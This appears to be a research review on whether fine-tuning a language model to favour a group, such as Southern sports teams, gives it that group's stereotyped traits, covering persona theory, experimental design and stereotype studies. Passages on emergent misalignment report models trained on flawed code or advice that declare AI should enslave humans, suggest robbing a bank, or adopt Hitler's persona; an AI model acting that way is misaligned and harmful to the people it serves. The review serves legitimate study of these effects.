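# Does training a language model to favour a group give it the group's stereotyped character?

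## What the question asks and how it could be tested

Language models learn from text written by and about people, and that text associates supporters of a group with particular traits. Most readers could say something about the temper, politics and taste in music of a sports team's typical fan, a party's typical voter or a country's typical citizen. Developers can make a model favour one of these groups by fine-tuning, which means further training an already trained model on a small, chosen set of examples. It is an open question whether the model learns only the preference or also takes on the typical supporter's character.

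*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) tests whether training a model to favour Southern US sports teams changes its answers to political questions. Terry trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on 99 examples. Each example asked for the model's favourite sports team and gave only a Southern team's name as the reply, such as Clemson football. Another copy learned from 98 examples to name teams from coastal states. Terry then asked both copies to rate their support for the second amendment, which protects the right to bear arms, from 0 to 9, and asked them eight other political questions. The two copies mostly answered alike, contrary to Terry's prediction.

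No example mentions guns, so it takes some explaining why anyone would predict a difference at all.

### Where a model's characters come from

Pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, teaches it to predict how a document continues. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that doing this well requires some representation of the people in the text. In one of their examples, a base model, which has only been pretrained, completes a story in which Linda wants a job reference and David secretly wants the same job. In the completion, David writes her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model needs some representation of what David wants. From here on, "persona" means a consistent pattern of behaviour across tasks that a short description of a character can capture, such as "a grudging colleague" or "a retired colonel".

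Post-training then works on one persona, the character a user meets by default. Developers take dialogues between a user and a character labelled the Assistant, and adjust the model until the Assistant's replies are helpful, accurate and harmless. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 roles and recorded the internal activity that went with each. The default Assistant was at one extreme of the main dimension of variation, near evaluators, reviewers and consultants, and bards and ghosts were at the other. Lu and colleagues could examine the base version of only one model, and they found nearly the same dimensions there, so post-training seems to have placed the Assistant within a range of characters the base model already represented. They conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant's position in that range.

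Fine-tuning on team names starts from this loosely held position, and from a model that already has preferences. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, compared 102 models across 42 categories of brand and found that they name Nike when asked to name a running shoe but Brooks when asked to recommend one. In three open training pipelines, pretraining had already associated the recommended brand with advice. A later stage, which trains on judgments about which of two answers is better, shifted the models' picks by a further 11 to 24 points, although its data contained almost no brands. Training can evidently shift preferences that its examples hardly mention, and this happens before anyone trains the model to favour a team.

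Here, a stereotype is a trait that the pretraining text links to a group, whether or not the group's members have it. *Stereotypes*, by the economists Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), proposes that people form such links by overweighting the types that are more frequent in a group than in some reference group. People judge a type *t* roughly by the ratio P(*t* | group) / P(*t* | reference group), and give too little weight to its plain frequency, P(*t* | group). Stereotypes formed this way contain a "kernel of truth", exaggerate differences between similar groups, and change with the comparison group. The theory describes human judgment, but it may also be relevant to language models because humans wrote most of the pretraining text.

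Nationhood Lab, a project on regional differences in the United States, reports survey figures in which 50 percent of households in the Deep South have no firearm, against 78 percent in the region around New York City. Armed households are therefore about twice as common in the Deep South, which is enough to make the gun owner the stereotypical Southerner in comparison with New York, even though half of Deep South homes have no gun. A model that reproduced the survey would describe a Clemson fan quite differently from one that reproduced the stereotype.

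### How a narrow lesson could reach an unrelated opinion

To get from team names to gun laws, a model would have to draw a conclusion that its training data never states. This is called out-of-context reasoning. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) defines it as reaching a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning doesn't appear in the context (the text the model has in front of it). In one of the paper's examples, a model immediately names the winner of the literature Nobel in the year Taylor Swift was born (Camilo José Cela, 1989), without writing out any steps.

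The inductive variety is closer to the sports case. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on pairs of numbers linked by an unstated function such as *x* + 14. Afterwards, the model could write the function as code and invert it without any example pairs in the prompt. The 99 team names likewise share an unstated property, Southernness. But the model would also have to connect the region to what people there supposedly think, and that connection has to come from pretraining because the fine-tuning data don't contain it.

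The best-known example of narrow training having broad effects is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrowly harmful examples becomes broadly harmful. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and did not mention it. On a set of selected questions, most of them unrelated to code, the resulting model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model never did. Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on the same flawed code when the user had openly asked for flaws. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the code causes the misalignment more than the code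 itself does.

OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes the same effect in a model trained on wrong car-maintenance advice. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model proposed robbing a bank. Based on this effect, OpenAI's researchers suggest asking, as a rule of thumb, what sort of person would excel at the training task and how that person would behave elsewhere. Marks and colleagues ask nearly the same question: "What sort of character would say *y* in response to *x*?"

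The rule, applied to the 99 team names, suggests a Southern sports fan and perhaps that fan's politics. On this view, the model infers a character and adopts all of it. The rival view is that training shifts traits without the model inferring any group. Emergent misalignment does not settle which view is right for favouring, because its training data gives much stronger evidence about character. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's code is probably careless or malicious, while almost anyone could like Clemson football.

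### Favouring, claiming and imitating

Experiments in this area use at least three kinds of training signal, and discussions often run them together.

*Favouring* means training a model to prefer or praise an entity without saying that the model belongs to it. Terry's data are of this kind, since nothing in them identifies the model as a Southerner, but the distinction is less clear in sport because having a favourite team already makes someone a fan. It is clearer for a company or a country, since a model can recommend one firm's products without presenting itself as an employee.

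*Claimed identity* training makes the model say that it is a member, product or instance of some kind. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2026), in *What Happens When a Model Thinks It Is AGI?*, trained models to claim to be artificial general intelligence and then looked for changes in what the models would do. A sporting equivalent would be a model trained to say it grew up in South Carolina. Because the training names the group, the model only has to work out what members of the group are like.

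*Group voice* is training on text written as a typical member would write it. This text may already contain part of the character. If the examples are gruff, a model could become gruff by copying them, without inferring anything about Southerners. To separate voice from content, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, wrote answers to 100 questions about music in the voice of a conservative, working-class country fan, then rewrote them in ChatGPT's standard tone with the content unchanged. Any shift that remains when a model is trained on the rewritten answers cannot come from the voice.

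A result from one of these signals cannot be assumed to hold for the others. For example, evidence that a model becomes conservative when it *says* it is Southern would not settle the sports question.

### The matched-pair test

Training a model to favour a group can shift a trait that the training examples never mention towards that group's stereotype, which is stereotype transfer. It can also shift the trait in a way that doesn't depend on which group is favoured, or leave the trait unchanged.

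An experiment could tell these apart by training two copies of one model to favour different groups, A and B, whose stereotypes point opposite ways on some trait T. The two copies would have the same training settings, and their datasets would differ only in the group favoured, with the same questions, form of reply and number of examples. A third copy, the control, would be trained on neutral preferences, such as favourite colours or teams drawn evenly from the whole country. All three would then be scored on T. Stereotype transfer requires that the difference between the first two scores, T(A) − T(B), has the sign expected from the stereotypes, and that the A and B models each differ from the control on T.

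It helps to split the result into two parts. The shared part, (T(A) + T(B))/2 − T(control), is how far the two models moved together. The group part, (T(A) − T(B))/2, is how far the choice of group pushed them apart. With invented scores for support for gun rights, A Southern and B coastal, the possibilities look like this:

| A | B | Control | Shared part | Group part | Reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
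| 6.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 0 | +1.5 | Transfer |
| 6.0 | 6.1 | 4.5 | +1.55 | −0.05 | Change without transfer |
| 7.0 | 6.0 | 4.5 | +2.0 | +0.5 | Some transfer, on top of a larger unrelated change |
| 6.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | +0.75 | +0.75 | Unsettled: only one model moved |

The last row fails the test because a quirk of the A dataset would produce the same scores. The coastal stereotype might also just happen to match the control's existing views, and testing another pair of groups would show whether it does.

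Now suppose the untrained model scores 4.0. In both of the top two rows, the A model has risen from 4.0 to 6.0. An experimenter who trained only the Southern model and compared it with the original would conclude in both cases that Southern loyalty had made the model favour gun rights more, and would be wrong in one of them. Adding the B model, as Terry did, exposes the error. But without a trained control, it is unclear whether the shift shared by both models comes from favouring teams or from any fine-tuning in that format. Terry suggests one possible cause. The original model tends to deny having opinions, and every training example has it state one. The control must learn this habit too, so it has to be trained on preferences of its own rather than on, say, arithmetic.

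Shared shifts like this are common enough to worry about. Graham and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with right-leaning, left-leaning or balanced answers, and even the balanced models ended up to the right of the untrained one. They take this as a sign that balanced economics still has right-wing associations. If so, the balanced models are not a fully neutral control, but they are still a fairer baseline than the untrained model. The researchers also asked questions with no plausible political content, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. Answers to these barely changed, which suggests that the other shifts were not caused by a general disturbance of the model.

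The most direct measurement comes from Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They trained models towards each of 24 traits and measured spillover, the change in one trait caused by training a different one. They also trained three copies of each model on data designed to bring out no particular trait. Those copies still shifted, in Qwen3.5-9B by about half as much as typical spillover. Qwen3.5-9B also came to care less about the user and to refuse fewer harmful requests under a wide range of trainings. Hunter and colleagues use "drift" for the part of a change that does not depend on which trait was trained. In Qwen3.5-9B, drift was largely back towards the base model, as if almost any fine-tuning undid some of the post-training. A forecast that ignored the target trait and used only the average shift from other runs correlated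 at 0.58 with the observed spillover.

Drift can also hide or shrink an effect. Some of the models that Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained to claim to be AGI often showed concerning behaviour, but the control also showed it fairly often, so only a small difference could be attributed to the claim.

The control's score must leave room for the predicted change, because a stereotype that predicts strong support cannot show up if the control already answers 9 out of 9. Erratic answers can also mislead. A model that picks digits from 0 to 9 at random averages 4.5, which looks like moderation on any question where the original model gave a firm answer. A difference counts only if it is larger than the difference between two copies with the same training, so each dataset needs several runs. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, though their three neutral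 copies give some idea of the spread.

The test shows whether the model picked up a stereotype, but it is weaker on why. A large shared part with no group part could still reflect a less specific persona. Both of Terry's models might have become "someone with blunt opinions who likes sport", for example. A clear group part could come from the model inferring a Southern persona or from direct associations between team names and political words. Telling these apart probably requires looking inside the model, for example with persona vectors, which are directions in its internal activity that each track a single trait.

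The test also depends on correctly predicting whether training will strengthen or weaken a trait. An experimenter's hunch about Southerners is a poor guide, because the relevant link between Southerners and the trait is the one that particular model learned in pretraining. The prediction should therefore come from questioning the model before fine-tuning.

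## What pretrained models associate with groups

To find out which traits a pretrained model links to a group, researchers either ask it to describe members of the group or tell it that it is a member and see how its answers change. The two methods often give different results. This matters because training a model to favour a group gives it the group's stereotyped character only if the model starts to answer like a typical supporter, rather than just describing one.

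### Measuring links between groups and traits

Early work used scales from social psychology. The Agency-Beliefs-Communion model (Koch and colleagues, 2016) describes a group's stereotype with 16 pairs of opposed traits. Six pairs concern agency, or social and economic success (such as poor–wealthy), four concern beliefs (such as conservative–liberal), and six concern communion, roughly warmth and honesty (such as cold–warm). *Theory-Grounded Measurement of U.S. Social Stereotypes in English Language Models* (Cao, Sotnikova and colleagues, 2022) applied these scales to BERT and RoBERTa, two early models that fill in missing words.

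One of their measures compares how likely a trait is with and without the group's name in the sentence:

score(group, trait) = log [ P(trait | "*group* are ___") / P(trait | "___ are ___") ]

The denominator corrects for words that are common whatever the group. Subtracting the score for "poor" from the score for "wealthy" places the group on a scale between the two. Another measure is how far the weights in the last layer would have to move for a given trait to become the model's top prediction.

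US participants rated 25 groups on the same 16 pairs, reporting how American society views each group, not their own opinion. RoBERTa with the weight-based measure matched these ratings best, with a Kendall's τ of 0.199 (0 means that two rankings are unrelated, 1 that they are identical). That is a fairly weak match, although about two in three of the model's strongest associations agreed with the human ratings. Because the raters reported society's view, the study measured stereotypes, not their accuracy. Cao and colleagues tested the models on parties and nationalities, among other groups, but not on sports fans or customers of particular companies.

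Today's models do very well on direct tests of bias (Claude Opus scores 99.7 percent on BBQ, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark), but they still show these associations when they write freely. For *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) had 23 recent models write about 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one attribute of the main character, such as being conservative, and left the others open. Other models then extracted the character's age, job, religion and so on from the story. The researchers kept an association between attributes *a* and *b* if it was statistically significant and *b* was at least twice as common among characters with *a* as among characters in general (a "lift", P(*b* | *a*) / P(*b*), of at least 2). Lift is nearly the ratio that Bordalo and colleagues use to explain human stereotypes, with all the stories as the reference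 group.

The procedure found 1,580 associations. Human raters judged about 15 percent of them harmful, and a quarter of the harmful ones appeared in at least half of the models. One link, from conservative to retired, appeared in all ten languages. Others depended heavily on the language of the prompt, and roughly half of a given model's harmful associations appeared in only one or two languages. An experimenter who questions a model in English may therefore predict the wrong result for a test in Italian. Le Jeune and colleagues asked raters whether each pattern is common in real life but did not check it against population statistics, so their list mixes stereotypes with accurate averages, such as the link from senior to retired.

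Stereotypes often mix good and bad traits, which could help with the matched-pair test. *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (2026) scored 34 regional identities for warmth and competence in six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In all six, regions that scored higher on warmth tended to score lower on competence, with correlations from −0.16 to −0.56. These scores measure the models' stereotypes and were not checked against the regions' actual inhabitants. If a model trained to favour a region with a warm but less competent image takes on the stereotype, it should become both warmer and less competent. If it only comes to approve of the region in general, there is no reason to expect it to become less competent.

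The most important link for Terry's sports experiment is between tastes and politics. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) found that two models could reliably guess the politics of people posting on Reddit and Debate.org, even from posts that were not explicitly political. The words that gave the models most confidence included "Taylor Swift" and "Tesla" as well as obvious ones like "abortion". The guesses could be checked against real users, so they reflect accurate group differences at least in part. However, Swift and Tesla have both become politicised, and Clemson football may be a much weaker cue.

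Later training doesn't seem to remove such associations. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which are trained further to follow requests. When a prompt gave the model a demographic identity and an occupation, tuning raised the expertise of the answers but left the order of the demographic groups largely unchanged. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) similarly found that models built on the same pretrained model have more similar cognitive biases than models tuned on the same data, but it did not study traits of groups.

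### Stereotypes and group averages

A model that expects Republicans to prefer private health insurance may simply be right. To separate a stereotype from an accurate average, researchers need to know what the group's members say about themselves. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, took this from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey in which Democrats and Republicans place themselves on scales, mostly from 1 to 7. Six models then placed each party on ten of these scales, and so did human respondents. The researchers fitted the equation

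predicted position = actual average + γ × (actual average − other party's actual average)

If γ is 0, the prediction is accurate. If it is positive, the prediction has the right direction but exaggerates the difference.

The human respondents had an average γ of 0.44, while the models ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 8B to 1.66 for GPT-3.5 and Gemini. Qwen2.5-72B, a larger relative of the model that Terry trained, had 0.76. If Republicans actually averaged 4.5 on some question and Democrats 3.5, people would place Republicans at about 4.9, Qwen at about 5.3 and GPT-3.5 at about 6.2. The models' associations are therefore partly true, but they exaggerate the real differences more than people do.

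Some of this exaggeration may not be an error. The question was about where the *party* stands, and a party's platform can be more extreme than its voters. But people answered the same question, so this doesn't explain the gap between them and the models. The estimates are also noisy, and for three of the six models the standard deviation of γ was larger than its average. Still, if fine-tuning did bring in a model's picture of Republicans, the model's answers would probably be more strongly Republican than those of most Republicans.

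### Answering as a member of the group

A model can have distinct associations with a group but make little use of them when told that it belongs to the group. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026) showed 12 inkblots and abstract paintings to people and to two small models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 11B. In one condition, the model was given the prompt "You are a Republican" (or a Democrat, a city person and so on) and gave its own associations. In the other, it predicted what members of each group would see. A classifier then tried to identify the group from the words alone, with chance accuracy at 50 percent.

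When GPT-4o mini answered *as* a Republican or a Democrat, the classifier identified the party correctly 50.5 percent of the time. When it predicted what Republicans and Democrats would say, this rose to 90.4 percent. The corresponding figures for people were 49.3 and 65.0 percent. Real Republicans and Democrats saw much the same things in the pictures, so most of the difference the models predicted did not exist. Zhao and colleagues call this "stereotype hallucination". Their prediction prompt encouraged it by falsely stating that research had found group differences, but people who read the same statement exaggerated far less.

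This result is evidence against assuming that a known stereotype will become the model's own behaviour. The evidence is limited because inkblots have little to do with political party, and identity prompts did have a clear effect for introverts and extroverts. The paper's abstract says the stereotypes persisted after fine-tuning on participants' answers, but the method described in the paper puts three of a participant's answers in the prompt and asks for a fourth. This leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the experiment doesn't show what fine-tuning would do.

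When an identity prompt does change a model's answers, they can resemble an outsider's idea of the group. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, compared four models from 2023 with 3,200 people across 16 identities. For each identity they collected answers from members and imitations by non-members, to separate the stereotype from what members say. When asked what life is like with that identity, a model prompted to be a White person gave answers significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons. On political and similar questions, this happened in only 15 of 48. Wang and colleagues suggest that online text rarely records who wrote it, so text that names a group may well be written by an outsider. Sports fans may be an exception, because they write a lot about being fans.

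Party identities have much larger effects on political questions. Dong, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *Persona Setting Pitfall*, had GPT-4o and three other models respond to six Republican and six Democratic value statements, 100 times each, on a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). GPT-4o's averages were:

| Identity in the prompt | Republican statements | Democratic statements |
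| --- | --- | --- |
| None | −1.53 | +2.43 |
| Republican | +0.90 | −0.54 |
| Democrat | −2.54 | +2.84 |

With the Republican identity, GPT-4o moved 2.43 points towards the Republican statements and 2.97 points away from the Democratic ones. Dong and colleagues call the second shift outgroup bias and stress that it was at least as large as the first. With the Democratic identity, GPT-4o moved 1.02 points away from the Republican statements and 0.41 points towards the Democratic ones, although its support for Democratic statements was already so high that it could hardly rise.

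"Outgroup bias" suggests hostility to people, which the political half of the study doesn't show. One of the Democratic statements is that possessing marijuana for personal use should not be a crime, and someone can reject that without disliking Democrats. The gender half comes closer to showing hostility. The prompt "Suppose you are a man" raised agreement with hostile statements about women from −2.58 to −2.08, though that is still firm disagreement. The Republican prompt didn't mention gender, but it narrowed the gap between hostility to men and hostility to women from 1.52 to 0.93 points, which looks like a prompted version of stereotype transfer.

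However, the Republican prompt also told the model that it believed in fewer government services and free markets. When the prompt gave only the party label or only the belief, the effects were in the same direction but much smaller. A stated belief is stronger evidence about character than a favourite team is. The study also did not compare the model's answers with those of real Republicans and Democrats, so it measured how far an identity moves the answers, but not whether they reflect a stereotype or an accurate average.

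Sommerauer, Rambelli and Caselli (2025), in *Simulating Identity, Propagating Bias*, looked for stereotypes in how abstractly models write. Psychologists have found that people use more abstract language about behaviour that fits a stereotype. The researchers took 710 pairs of a group and a trait from Reddit, where users had reported stereotypes that were true of themselves, such as a German who is always on time. Six open models, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, wrote short texts about the group with that trait, without it, and with a random trait instead. They wrote as an ordinary assistant and as 11 personas, such as a conservative or a baby boomer.

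The texts hardly varied in abstraction. With political personas, texts by Qwen2.5-72B averaged 2.95 out of 5 for concreteness on stereotypical traits, 2.96 on negated ones and 2.94 on random ones. Sommerauer and colleagues conclude that all the texts are generic and stereotyped, whatever the persona. An equally good reading is that the measure doesn't detect stereotypes in models, since texts about a random trait, such as a German hating mice, score the same as texts about a stereotypical one, such as a German being punctual. The study measured a linguistic marker of stereotyping and did not compare the texts with the facts about any group.

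A model can also apply a group's image to its user. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the demographic profiles of 1,000 real respondents to the World Values Survey and had the models answer 55 of its questions for each person. In five models, the profile raised the correlation between the model's answers and the person's real ones, from 0.34 to 0.61 for Llama 3.1 70B. But the answers also became less individual. In 81 percent of cases for GPT-5.1 and 83 percent for Qwen2.5-72B, the model's answers were closer to the group's median than the person's own answers were, against a human baseline of about 50 percent. The researchers also shuffled the group labels 10,000 times and found that, in five models, the shift towards the group median was stronger with the true labels than chance would explain.

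Zhong and colleagues call this stereotyping, but the median comes from real members, so they mainly measure pull towards an accurate group average. A statistician who knew only someone's age, education and region would also guess close to the average, and would score nearly 100 percent. Five of the seven models exaggerated the differences between groups, which is better evidence of stereotypes in the narrower sense.

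The pull weakened from an average of 66 percent to 44 percent when a conversation about careers or investments replaced the profile. This may be relevant to favouring, because Terry's examples, like the conversations, contain no explicit label such as "Southerner". But unlike team names, a conversation also reveals things about the individual.

### Whether one model's associations predict another's

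Even a clear result about one model may not hold for another. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 57 persona attributes, including demographic traits, values and daily habits. The study used seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each made up of a base model and a version with further training. The researchers gave a model two prompts that differed in one attribute, such as high or low tolerance for risk, and measured how much its preference between two answers changed. They compared the size of this effect before and after the further training.

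Training strengthened some effects and weakened others. In OLMo-3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but weakened the effects of gender in all three tasks. Across the seven pairs, the average effect after training ranged from 0.76 to 4.96 times its original size.

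Zhou and colleagues then asked whether the pattern of strengthening and weakening in one model predicts the pattern in another. They fitted a separate multiplier for each attribute and task on 181 questions and tested the predictions on 45 new ones. OLMo-3's own multipliers removed 3.1 percentage points more of the prediction error than a single multiplier for all attributes and tasks. Multipliers borrowed from the other six pairs did worse than the single multiplier, by 1.8 points on average. Of the 42 possible transfers between pairs, 40 were worse than the single multiplier, 29 of them significantly. A more flexible method of borrowing removed the significant losses but brought no significant benefit. Borrowing did not clearly help even between Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1, which share a pretrained model.

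These models had general post-training, but nobody trained them to favour a group, so any conclusion about that kind of training is an inference. If general post-training strengthens the influence of gender or region in one model and weakens it in another, training to favour a group could produce a stereotype in the first but not the second. Terry's result for one Qwen model is then weak evidence about OLMo or GPT models, and a positive result would have been just as hard to generalise.

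This is compatible with the overlap that Le Jeune and colleagues found between models. The effects that Zhou and colleagues measured generally kept their direction through training, so models may share much of a stereotype's content but differ in how strongly it affects their answers. In base models, a trait inserted into a detailed profile of a person had only 2 to 10 percent of the effect it had alone. A trained preference for a team is also added to an existing character, the Assistant, but nobody has tested whether that character weakens the preference in the same way.

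The main experiment measured only how strongly an attribute shifts the models' answers. To test accuracy, the researchers used US opinion surveys to check whether models get the direction of real differences between groups right. The models were right 57 to 70 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, and two halves of the human sample agreed 95 percent of the time. Models do better on Republicans and Democrats, as Jeoung and colleagues found, probably because so much text describes the two parties' views. For a less familiar group, using survey data on its real members to predict a model's shift could easily give the wrong direction.

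## The view that the model infers a character and adopts all of it

A model can associate a group with a certain character without showing that character in its own answers, as GPT-4o mini did with the inkblots. According to the first of the two main views, fine-tuning can make the character appear in the answers, because the training examples are replies by the Assistant and so are evidence of what the Assistant is like. The model infers a character who would give those replies and fills in the character's other traits, such as temper and politics, from what it learned in pretraining.

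### Training examples as evidence about the speaker

In Marks and colleagues' version of this view, the persona selection model, pretraining teaches a model a distribution over personas. This includes many hypotheses about the Assistant, such as that it is helpful or that it is rude. Training on a reply to a prompt gives more weight to the hypotheses under which the Assistant would give that reply, and less to the others. The result is still a distribution, so chance and the course of a conversation affect which version of the Assistant a user gets.

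On this account, training on insecure code makes a model broadly misaligned because people who slip security flaws into code are more likely than others to be malicious or subversive. The account also explains why the same code causes little misalignment when the user has openly asked for flaws, since anyone who follows instructions would then supply them. Marks and colleagues compare this to a child who becomes a bully if praised for bullying, but a good actor if praised for playing a bully in a school play.

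Emergent misalignment may not depend on a character, because one kind of bad behaviour might simply lead to similar kinds. Marks and colleagues also cite a case that is harder to explain without a character. Researchers trained a model to respond like the good Terminator from the film *Terminator 2*. When a prompt then said that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, the model behaved like that film's evil Terminator. The training replies showed only the good Terminator, so the model must have drawn on what it had learned about the character in pretraining.

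Evans, who worked on many of these experiments, gives a similar account in a 2026 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. Evans says that to the underlying model, the Assistant is "just another character", like the bloggers whose writing the model learned to predict. According to Qureshi's (2026) written summary of the interview, Evans thinks the likeliest explanation is that fine-tuning can alter the model's idea of who the Assistant is.

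Evans also suggests why training on insecure code changes the model's whole character and not only its code. Hardly anyone in the pretraining text sabotages Python programs but is kind and honest about everything else. A generally malicious assistant would write the same code and is more likely to begin with. Evans adds that "we don't have a full explanation", because neural networks can also learn very specific behaviours that don't spread.

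This argument is much weaker for favouring. An assistant that likes Clemson football and is otherwise unchanged isn't strange, so the training data gives less evidence of a different character.

Still, two experiments that Evans describes in the 80,000 Hours interview had broad effects without any harmful training data. In the first, the team trained a model on 90 answers about topics such as its favourite soup and composer. Each answer was true of Adolf Hitler, but none was enough to identify him. The model then said its name was Adolf Hitler and expressed his political views, although the team had kept politics out of the data. About 70 answers were enough in one variation, and a similar method worked for US presidents.

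In the second experiment, the training examples asked for the name of a bird, and each reply gave a 19th-century name that people no longer use. After about 200 examples, the model mentioned the electric telegraph when asked about recent inventions, and it expressed some of the period's beliefs about gender. This resembles stereotype transfer, where the group is the people of a period. However, the effect appears in only some models, and the researchers don't know why. Obsolete bird names are also much stronger evidence about the speaker than a favourite team is, because almost nobody alive today would use them.

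### A worked example

The view can be written as a calculation. Let *D* be the training examples and *c* a possible character. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, gives

P(*c* | *D*) ∝ P(*c*) × P(*D* | *c*)

Here P(*c*) is the character's weight before training (the prior), and P(*D* | *c*) is the probability that this character would give the replies in the examples (the likelihood). The new rate of some trait *t* is then an average over characters, weighted by how probable each one has become:

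P(*t* | *D*) = Σ P(*t* | *c*) × P(*c* | *D*)

Suppose that there are only three characters and that *t* is a conservative answer to a political question. All the numbers are invented.

| Character | Prior | Likelihood of the examples | Weight after training | Conservative answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assistant with one new preference | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 10% |
| Southern fan | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 60% |
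| Another fan | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 35% |

Before training, the model answers conservatively 13.5 percent of the time (0.90 × 10 + 0.04 × 60 + 0.06 × 35). After training, the rate is about 25 percent. The Assistant is still the most probable character, but the Southern fan's weight has risen from 4 to 31 percent.

If the first likelihood is 0.10 instead of 0.01, an assistant with one new preference explains the examples as well as a Southern fan does. The rate of conservative answers is then about 12 percent, slightly lower than before training, because the examples do little except rule out the other fan. With these numbers, the rate rises only if the first likelihood is below about 0.06. The prediction therefore depends on how well "the same assistant, with one odd preference" explains the examples.

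An assistant that has learned to name a Southern team whenever someone asks might explain Terry's data better than any real fan would. Real fans tend to have one favourite team, whereas Terry's examples name Southern teams in general.

The number of examples makes little difference here because the 99 replies aren't independent pieces of evidence. Any hypothesis that explains the first ten Southern teams also predicts an eleventh, so the eleventh adds almost nothing. If the replies were independent, and a Southern fan were just 10 percent more likely than the Assistant to give each one, together they would favour the fan by 1.1⁹⁹, or about 12,500 to 1, and the model would almost certainly become a Southern fan. The facts about Hitler are different because a taste in soup doesn't predict a taste in philosophers, so no simple rule covers all 90 answers, though one particular person does. This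 may be why training on many different tastes can give the model a whole character even if training on many examples of one taste doesn't.

The 60 percent in the table must be the rate at which the model answers conservatively when it *plays* a Southern fan. The rate it would *predict* for Southern fans may be much higher. If a model behaves as GPT-4o mini did with the inkblots, the two fans in the table would have about the same rate, and training on Southern teams would have no more effect than training on any other teams.

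Even if the view is right, two matched models may not differ much. Suppose that "another fan" is a coastal fan, and that a second model learns to name coastal teams. If the likelihoods of the two fans swap, the second model's rate of conservative answers also rises, from 13.5 to about 20 percent, because both kinds of fan are more conservative than the Assistant. The two models end up only 5 points apart, although each has partly become a fan. An experimenter might attribute the shared rise to drift when an inferred character caused it.

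### Why a thin description yields a stereotype

The calculation so far doesn't imply that the inferred character will be a stereotype. The argument that it will be starts from the fact that tastes, class and politics are correlated in human text, which is why models can guess a Reddit user's politics from a mention of Taylor Swift. Knowing one taste changes the odds on many other traits but leaves most of the person unknown. A novelist who knows only that a character supports Clemson can base the rest on little except what Clemson supporters are usually like.

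In the calculation, "a Southern fan" stands for a vast number of possible people. Some are conservative and some are not, and averaging over them gives the typical fan as the pretraining text portrays one. Further details rule out most of these people. If the fan is also a retired botanist who sings in a choir and drives an electric car, the typical Southern fan is a poor guide to how she votes. The model falls back on a stereotype when the data contain very little about a character, so more data about the character should weaken the stereotype.

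This fits the weak effect that Zhou and colleagues found for traits inserted into detailed profiles. But it is a problem for the view when applied to favouring, because developers have already specified the Assistant's character through a great many dialogues, and 99 team names add little to them. The argument applies fully only if fine-tuning replaces the Assistant with a new character. If the model keeps the Assistant and adds a favourite team, the other traits are already settled.

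### Experiments on out-of-context reasoning

On this view, the model must use out-of-context reasoning to infer a character from the replies, and then to infer the character's other traits. Several experiments tested parts of this, the earliest on models that are now very old.

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model can act out a character it has only read about. They fine-tuned GPT-3, a base model from 2020, on descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots, such as one called Pangolin that answers in German, but included no examples of the chatbots' replies. They then gave the model a chatbot's name and a question for it to answer. When the training data repeated a single description of each chatbot 300 times, the model gave the right kind of reply at most 6 percent of the time, against 2 percent without fine-tuning, and the researchers attributed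 the difference to noise. With 300 different wordings of each description, it reached 17 percent. When the prompt named only the company behind the chatbot, so that the model had to combine two facts from separate documents, the best score was 9 percent, from LLaMA-13B.

The scores are low, although they improved with model size. Training a model to favour a group also resembles the harder version of the task, because both require the model to make a link that no single training example contains.

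Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model can work out what its training data have in common. In one experiment, they trained GPT-3.5 on the distances between a hidden city, such as Paris, labelled only "City 50337", and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. The model named the hidden city correctly 56 percent of the time, averaged over five hidden cities. It also put 57 percent of its probability on the correct local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. This is a small example of both steps, because the model inferred the city from distances and got the food from pretraining. But the training used about 5,000 examples per city, and the researchers warned that the ability was unreliable and that models of the time were unlikely to show it in realistic settings.

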